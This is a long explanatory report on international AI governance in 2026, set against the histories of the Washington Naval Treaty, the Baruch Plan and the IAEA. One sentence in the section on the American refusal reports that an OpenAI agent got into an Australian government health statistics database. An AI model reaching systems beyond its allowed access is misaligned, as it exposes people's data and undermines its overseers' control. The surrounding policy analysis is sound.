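# Historical precedents for negotiating binding international rules on dangerous technologies, and what they imply for frontier AI

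## What a binding international rule is, and where talks on AI stand

Since the First World War, governments have repeatedly tried to agree on limits to dangerous technologies. They have negotiated over battleships, nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, chemical weapons, landmines, ozone-destroying chemicals and pandemics. Some talks produced rules that nearly every state now accepts, while others collapsed or ended in a text that the most important states refused to sign.

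Some governments, researchers and company heads now want international rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule that bound neither the United States nor China would not cover most frontier AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

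### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It can also be called a convention, a protocol or an agreement. Most of the general rules on making and leaving treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified that convention but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

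The Council of Europe's convention on AI illustrates the steps well because it has passed through nearly all of them. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers gave government negotiators a mandate to write a binding text. The negotiation took two years and, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, included the EU and 11 non-member states, among them the United States. On 17 May 2024 the ministers adopted the convention, which fixed its wording but did not bind any state to follow it.

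The treaty then opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Signing endorses the text but creates only a limited obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it won't, but it does not have to carry out the treaty.

A state that has signed a treaty commits to it through ratification, the formal act of accepting the treaty as binding. Governments usually need approval at home first. A US president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty under the Constitution's treaty clause. The EU needed the consent of its Parliament, which approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The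 EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026.

A ratified treaty may still bind no one, because most treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to LexBlog. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived that day, the waiting period would have run into 2027. The convention therefore cannot be in force in December 2026, although some websites list it as in force.

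Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, gives a procedural and a political reason for the slow pace of ratification. The procedural reason is that parliaments, ministries and legal reviewers all take time. The political reason is that entry into force would create a conference of the parties, a standing meeting of the member governments, which could not punish anyone but could gradually settle what the convention's broad phrases require. Governments have already gained some credit for supporting AI rules by signing. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose work the article draws on, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal.

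States can also leave a treaty. Many treaties permit withdrawal after a notice period, which gives the other parties time to react but can't stop a state that has decided to leave. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires twelve months' notice. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 that it would leave the European convention against torture, and its exit took effect on 1 November 2026, as Новини.LIVE's *Росія вийшла з Конвенції Ради Європи проти катувань 1 листопада* (2026) reports. The convention's inspectors lost their mandate to visit Russian prisons but keep it in the 46 remaining states.

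### Consensus, votes and exceptions

Before states can sign a treaty, negotiators have to agree on a text, and the decision rule strongly affects its content. Under consensus, a text passes only if no participating state objects, so any of them, including the one whose behaviour prompted the talks, can block or weaken it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule for international conferences, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless they choose a different rule by the same majority.

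Consensus can be very slow. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts the UN talks on state behaviour in cyberspace. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms. The next round, in 2016–17, deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war.

Voting avoids the deadlock, but the outvoted states can stay out of the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It is in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* argues that the leading AI powers could likewise stay out of a UN treaty aimed at them, if the UN manages to agree on one at all.

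Negotiators have two common ways of getting reluctant states to join a treaty. One is the framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later protocols, which each state may accept or refuse. The other is to permit reservations, which are statements by which a state, on joining, excludes or changes a provision as it applies to itself. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that the treaty forbids or that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Both devices widen membership, but they can leave the treaty with few duties.

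### Pledges, declarations and companies

Much of what governments announce on AI is non-binding. Summit declarations, UN General Assembly resolutions addressed to states and UNESCO recommendations express a position, but a state that ignores one breaks no law. Voluntary pledges by companies, such as the accord that AI firms signed at the White House in September 2026, are even further from treaty law because no state has promised another state anything. Non-binding texts can still matter because they spread a shared vocabulary and later treaties often borrow their wording.

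A treaty can be binding even though no world police force exists to enforce it. If a party breaks it, the others can protest, in some cases suspend their own compliance, or go to an international court if the accused state has accepted that court's jurisdiction.

A treaty binds only its state parties, meaning the states that have consented to it and for which it is in force. Companies are normally not parties. Governments take on the duties and impose them on companies through national law, so a treaty affects a frontier developer (a company that trains frontier AI models) only if the state with jurisdiction over that company has joined the treaty and passed laws to implement it.

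The AI convention's obligations cover public authorities and private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take other measures. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on its existing AI Act for companies that market, supply or use AI systems within the EU. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. According to The Loop, the convention also exempts AI systems used for national security.

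### What exists for AI in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI in the United States or China, a fairly safe inference from the status of existing treaties. The only AI-specific treaty with general scope is the Council of Europe's. It has not entered into force, the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed it. It also addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than how powerful a model may become or how fast a company may build it.

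Older treaties still apply to what people do with AI. A state that has renounced chemical weapons by treaty violates that treaty if it makes them, whether or not an AI model was used to design them. But such treaties govern the weapon and do not cover the training of the model. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons likewise concern only one military use of AI.

National rules are not a substitute for binding international ones, because a government can change its own rules without other countries' agreement. China requires labels on AI-generated content and registers algorithms. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues stress that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

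The UN General Assembly has created two bodies on AI, and neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. It presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session under its current mandate.

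The consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack chips, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Any treaty talks would face the same split. A safety treaty that offered poorer states nothing would probably struggle to win their votes.

China is setting up a separate institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Such a body may be founded by treaty without limiting what its members build.

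[Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter of the United Nations Foundation, lists the proposals that leaders brought to the General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye asked for a UN convention and Singapore for a framework convention. Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, that AI must stay under human direction and control. None of this has yet produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, which would have to come first.

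Britain's plan is newer and has a date attached. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
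- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit is due in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait until then to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

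The British announcement leaves open whether the compact would be binding, but a political declaration seems much more likely. The G20 is an informal group that works by consensus and has no process for making treaties, and the AI principles it endorsed in 2019 were expressly non-binding (Turobov, 2025, *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). One clear advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are both members, though either could block the compact under the consensus rule.

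### The American refusal

On 23 September 2026, France, then president of the UN Security Council, convened a Council meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council can bind states that never signed a treaty on a subject, because UN members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. But each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

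Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, the administration's preferred word for AI. He said that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Anews' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also saw no reason to pause development. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer international cooperation.

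This was settled policy. Kratsios had already said "we totally reject global governance of AI" in New Delhi in February 2026, as The Telegraph India reported in *We reject global AI governance*. The refusal leaves very little room for an international regulator, but it does allow dialogue and narrow arrangements. In September, the same administration agreed to a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.

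Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States has a reason for this stance beyond ideology, which is that it needs little from other countries on AI. Most frontier models come from American companies, and the country controls a major part of the supply chain for compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI requires. Washington could change how those companies build or release models through federal or state law. It has no domestic standard that it wants others to copy, and it would have to open closely guarded models to outside checks in return for concessions it hardly values.

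The states with the most to gain from a treaty often have the least to offer in return. For example, on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can legislate about its own networks, but it has little say over how a company in San Francisco trains and contains its models. The US Congress already has that power.

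The argument is weaker where the danger comes from China. No act of Congress binds a Chinese developer, and The Indian Express column points out that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. If Washington came to fear those models, or feared losing a race it could not safely slow on its own, it would need another government's cooperation. The incident channel suggests that it already wants a little of that cooperation.

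Leicht allows for such a change, but expects it only when forced by an attack that threatens states themselves, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or an arms race that begins to cost the leaders too much. The model for the last is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Leicht says became possible once Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the United States had little need for more.

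## Battleship limits after the First World War (1921–1936)

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Talks opened on 12 November 1921, and the five powers signed 86 days later, on 6 February 1922.

Earlier attempts to limit arms had failed. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), which contains the opening speeches, describes the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. Both produced only resolutions calling limits on military spending desirable, and the German emperor had threatened to boycott the second if disarmament was on the agenda. By 1921 Germany had lost its fleet and five wartime allies controlled most of the world's naval power, so they could agree on limits among themselves.

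### The cost of the race

The United States was partway through a 1916 programme of 16 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers). Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, and was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Britain, deep in war debt, had ordered four new battle cruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, argued that each programme led to another, so the only way out was to stop building altogether.

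The United States could probably have outbuilt everyone, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Japan had more to fear from an unrestricted arms race. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the talks with a capital-ship fleet 55% the size of America's but a GDP only 18% as large.

### The opening offer

Hughes mastered the technical detail and kept his plan secret until the conference opened, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). He kept the support of American naval officers without letting them take control. Bringing in Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had led the Senate's opposition to the Treaty of Versailles, made it easier to win the two-thirds majority needed for ratification.

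On the first day, Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships and listed, by name or class, the ships that the three largest navies should give up.

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

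The three totals add up to 1,878,043 tons, the figure The Tampa Times printed that day. The newspaper gave a count of 66 ships, but the table has 70. The newspaper's count evidently leaves out the four British battle cruisers, which had only been ordered, although its tonnage figure includes them.

The United States would scrap the most, 45% of the total tonnage. It had already spent more than $330 million on the 15 new ships, and some were over 60% complete. Hughes said that no power should make such sacrifices alone, so the offer depended on Britain and Japan accepting their own cuts.

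Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the plan in principle within days. The Spectator (1921) reports him as saying that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he also saw an advantage in mutual limits, because the Americans would have to shrink the fleet that threatened Japan if Japan accepted a ceiling. Japan therefore expected to be worse off without a deal. This mattered because a bold American opening offer was not enough by itself, as the failure of the 1946 atomic offer shows.

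### What the five powers agreed

The hardest bargaining concerned one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was complete and refused to give it up. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States finished two nearly complete battleships, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. In exchange, the three navies scrapped more older ships.

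The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), sets long-term ceilings on total capital ship tonnage of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With ships of the maximum size, the United States and Britain could each have 15, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

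Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their western Pacific islands. Without such bases, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. Separate treaties signed at the same conference dealt with China and replaced Britain's alliance with Japan. The naval treaty entered into force in August 1923, after all five signatories had ratified it.

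### Counting ships and reading telegrams

Battleships suited a treaty because they were few and enormous, and building one took a large shipyard, years of work and a visible budget. Foreign naval attachés could follow most of this without special access. The treaty provided for no inspectors and instead required the parties to tell each other when they laid down, completed and replaced ships. They also agreed on a common measure of tonnage, called standard displacement, so that 35,000 tons meant the same for every navy.

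The system controlled the number of ships better than their exact size, because rivals could count ships from a distance but could not weigh them. Italy began two battleships in 1934 that came out thousands of tons over the limit, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were also too heavy.

American codebreaking helped secure the 60% ratio. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret office funded by the State and War Departments, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the conference. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to press for better terms, but its message showed that it would accept 60% as a last resort if the Pacific bases were frozen. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with little fear that Japan would walk away.

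The decoded Japanese telegrams probably got the United States better terms rather than making the treaty possible. The Japanese government had already decided how much it could concede, and Katō had his own reasons to settle. Yardley revealed the codebreaking in a 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*, which sold well in Japan and gave opponents of naval limits a new grievance.

### The race moves to cruisers

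The negotiators knowingly left the gap in the treaty. Hughes had proposed limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers (450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 270,000 for Japan) and the tonnage of submarines. France refused a low limit on submarines, so Britain refused to limit the smaller ships it needed to hunt them. Hughes had left aircraft out of his proposal because navies could easily adapt commercial ones.

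The final treaty capped aircraft carriers, but it let each party convert two capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, according to the U.S. Navy. The American and Japanese navies used this clause to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, producing some of the most powerful carriers of the next war.

The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser, but not how many a navy could build. According to the definitions reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, a vessel counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. The maximum soon became the standard design. Britain laid down its first 10,000-ton cruisers in 1924, Congress authorised eight American ones that December, and Japan was building its own.

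President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to close the gap. It met from 20 June to 4 August 1927 and failed. France and Italy declined to take part as full members, but the main dispute was between Britain and the United States over cruisers. Britain wanted 70, mostly small, to protect trade routes across its empire. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships with long range and 8-inch guns. It proposed limiting each country's cruisers to a total of 300,000 tons. Under that limit, 70 British cruisers would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each.

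The two governments had done little to narrow this difference beforehand, and naval officers had much more influence over the talks than Hughes had allowed them in 1921. Neither side would accept a formula that favoured the other's type of ship.

William Shearer, a lobbyist, later claimed credit for the failure. Three American shipbuilding companies had paid him to go to Geneva, where he gave journalists figures and anti-British arguments. The arrangement became public in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees. In the Senate inquiry that followed, company executives said they had sent him only as an observer.

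His work may have soured the press coverage, but it is a poor explanation for the collapse. The cruiser dispute would have existed without him, and he had reason to exaggerate his influence because he was suing for payment. Still, the shipbuilders stood to gain from new warship orders and hid their role, which later damaged trust in the American position.

### Japan leaves

The powers closed most of the cruiser gap in London in 1930. British and American leaders had prepared for the negotiations beforehand, and Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. France and Italy did not accept the new cruiser limits. The parties also agreed not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the treaty text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

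The London terms gave Japan about 70% of American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers saw this as a second humiliation. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, forced the treaty through over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot him that November. The army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 then weakened the civilian politicians who had supported limits.

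In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, ending the treaty for all five parties on 31 December 1936. Japan demanded naval equality at a new London conference and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it. This treaty (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) cut the maximum gun size to 14 inches, with an exception if any of the Washington powers stayed out. Japan did, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

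The treaty had nevertheless stopped the battleship race for about 14 years. Katō considered the ratio a good bargain in 1922, but by 1934 Japan's leaders found it intolerable. The treaty let a party whose security needs had changed call a conference to revise it, but amendments required mutual agreement, and the other powers would not grant Japan equality.

### Offers to slow AI in 2026

Calls to slow frontier AI became common in 2026, and 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. Like Hughes's speech, the letter starts from the premise that competitive pressure stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. But it asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace. It doesn't specify which models or how much compute anyone should give up, or how long any delay should last.

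Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to check but does not itself slow development. *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that he considered a broad international slowdown unlikely soon because governments would find it hard to verify.

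Specific figures came on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait before such use, starting at 60 to 90 days.

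These steps are specific and measurable, but small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Anthropic can also drop its pledge at any time. The naval problem of displacement has already appeared on a small scale. UA.News reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during the training delay and will make up some of the lost time.

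OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult. AI therefore still lacks an agreed equivalent of standard displacement. Compute would be easier to measure, but Amodei prefers rules based on what a model can do.

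No government appears to have offered to give up anything comparable to Hughes's ships. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason not to let the company write the rules, but a leader's offer can still be worth accepting. In 1921 the United States was on course to have the world's strongest battle fleet, and its offer to limit battleships was credible because it would scrap more tonnage than any other country would.

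Beijing has seen no such sacrifice in Amodei's plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay also included a request that Washington stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry called his warnings fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a plan for containment. Their reaction is understandable because Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" and slow down only within it. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

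Katō accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans gave up ships they were already building and agreed not to fortify most of their western Pacific islands. Amodei's plan would keep the chip restrictions in place and offer China no fixed reduction in return.

Chinese advisers answered the November proposals in similar terms. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that limits should apply only to systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese AI strategy institute, objected to powerful figures with vested interests setting the pace. But he wanted the United States and China to implement their new incident channel, starting with a shared definition of an AI accident and a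 list of incidents each side must report.

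## The failed plan to put atomic energy under international control (1945–1949)

In June 1946 the United States again opened a negotiation with a sweeping offer, this time about the atomic bomb, which no other country had. It proposed that an international authority take control of the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs, after which the United States would give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the terms. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

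American bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Less than five months later, in December, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month. Some scientists had wanted talks earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate before an arms race began.

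Proposals this radical would not normally have been taken seriously. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say these were, partly because of the shock of the bomb and partly because the war had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed. The physicists who had built the bomb also campaigned for international control, and in 1946 politicians and newspapers listened to them.

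### Ownership instead of inspection

The American plan began as a State Department study led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. They finished their report in March 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was its main author.

The Acheson–Lilienthal group thought a ban on bombs would fail if it relied on countries' promises and inspections, because power stations and bombs need much of the same material and equipment. A country could run a uranium enrichment plant legally for years, then start making bomb material in the same building. Inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended and know as much about the technology as the people they were watching. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory,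 notes the warning in the group's report that an agency which only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats.

The group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every plant that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research, including on weapons, to stay ahead of any country that cheated. Countries could still operate power reactors and laboratories under its licence. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) explains that this would have made verification fairly simple, because a government that had its own enrichment plant would already be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

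Under the plan, the authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none of them would gain a decisive lead.

Parts of the plan rested on weak technical assumptions. It counted on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) to make the fuel useless for bombs. The plan acknowledged that a skilled state could reverse the process, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Denaturing has never worked well enough to rely on. The plan also assumed that uranium was rare, but by the 1950s it had proved much more abundant.

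The report was vague about the most sensitive issue, the American bombs. It put their handover at the end of the process, set no date for the United States to stop making new ones, and did not settle whether the UN would destroy or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate, since some supporters of the plan wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the UN to have them.

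### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it with friends who knew little about atomic energy. He presented the result on 14 June 1946.

Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under his plan, a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources would be one of the first steps, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. He also left mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only license or inspect. This brought back some of the inspection problem that international ownership was supposed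 to remove.

The veto got the most attention, but several prominent Americans thought it was the wrong thing to fight over. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, argued that it would hardly matter in a crisis. If a state broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to drop the demand. The Soviet government had a practical reason to keep the veto, because the United States and its allies held most of the votes in the UN.

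The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then oversee the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the ban. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Historians generally believe that Moscow proposed the plan as propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

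Neither side moved much after that. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, sounded conciliatory when he reached New York in October, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally in the General Assembly. On 31 December 1946, 200 days after Baruch's speech, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was the only state whose consent mattered, and it could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

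The commission carried on until 1949 without result. Even Oppenheimer gave up on it, and in 1947 he asked Baruch's successor to take the United States out of the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs that year to more than 100 in 1949.

The Soviet test on 29 August 1949 surprised most American planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

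### Why the plan failed

Wallace made a strong case at the time that the order of steps was to blame. In a widely publicised attack on the plan, he argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. In 1921, Hughes had proposed that the three largest navies all make cuts at once, whereas Baruch put the American sacrifice last.

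A better sequence would have been hard to find, though. In 1921 each side had battleships to scrap, but in 1946 only the United States had bombs, so no first step could require equal sacrifices from both sides. Starting with control would have exposed the Soviet Union while the Americans stayed armed, and starting with disarmament would have made the United States give up its advantage before it had any assurance in return.

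Secrecy made this worse. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the US Air Force where the Soviet atomic plants were, and therefore what to bomb. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

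Soviet espionage probably hurt the plan too, but historians disagree about how much. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, a month before the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and public support for sharing atomic information fell. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley, who argues that spying damaged American trust in the Soviet Union, and Gregg Herken, who doubts that it had much effect on policy.

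American secrecy distorted the country's own policy. Groves was confident of a long monopoly partly because of a secret programme to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He would not discuss the programme, so few people could challenge his estimate. The belief that high-grade uranium was scarce therefore misled both sides of the American debate, leading Oppenheimer's group to think international ownership was practical and Groves to think the monopoly would last.

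Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the simplest and probably the best single explanation for the plan's failure. He fully committed the Soviet Union to building one after August 1945 and does not seem to have feared an arms race much. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. The evidence is thinner than for the American side because historians have had less access to Soviet records. Soviet policy also depended heavily on Stalin himself, and Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that his successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

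The charge of insincerity fits some of the Americans involved better than others. Historians such as Barton Bernstein find that the Acheson–Lilienthal group believed its plan could work. Baruch's sincerity is disputed. Shane Maddock treats his version as an obvious propaganda ploy, while other historians think Baruch sincerely regarded it as the most the United States could safely offer. Either way, he was comfortable with no deal, since that left the Americans ahead. Williams quotes him as saying "we've got it and they haven't". Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

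Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan, and that more competent policymaking would not have saved it. They seem right that the plan would have failed anyway, but the United States never offered to give up much in the early stages, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded to such an offer.

### A smaller agency with inspectors

The next attempt asked for much less, as it no longer made disarmament a condition. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The Soviet Union initially dismissed the proposal as propaganda but later joined the negotiations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, three and a half years after Eisenhower's proposal.

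The IAEA does not own mines or enrichment plants. Its main tool against the spread of weapons is a system of checks called safeguards, which works much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each site. Inspectors check those accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and measuring radiation to confirm what is inside. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it tries to detect the loss of that much soon enough for other governments to react.

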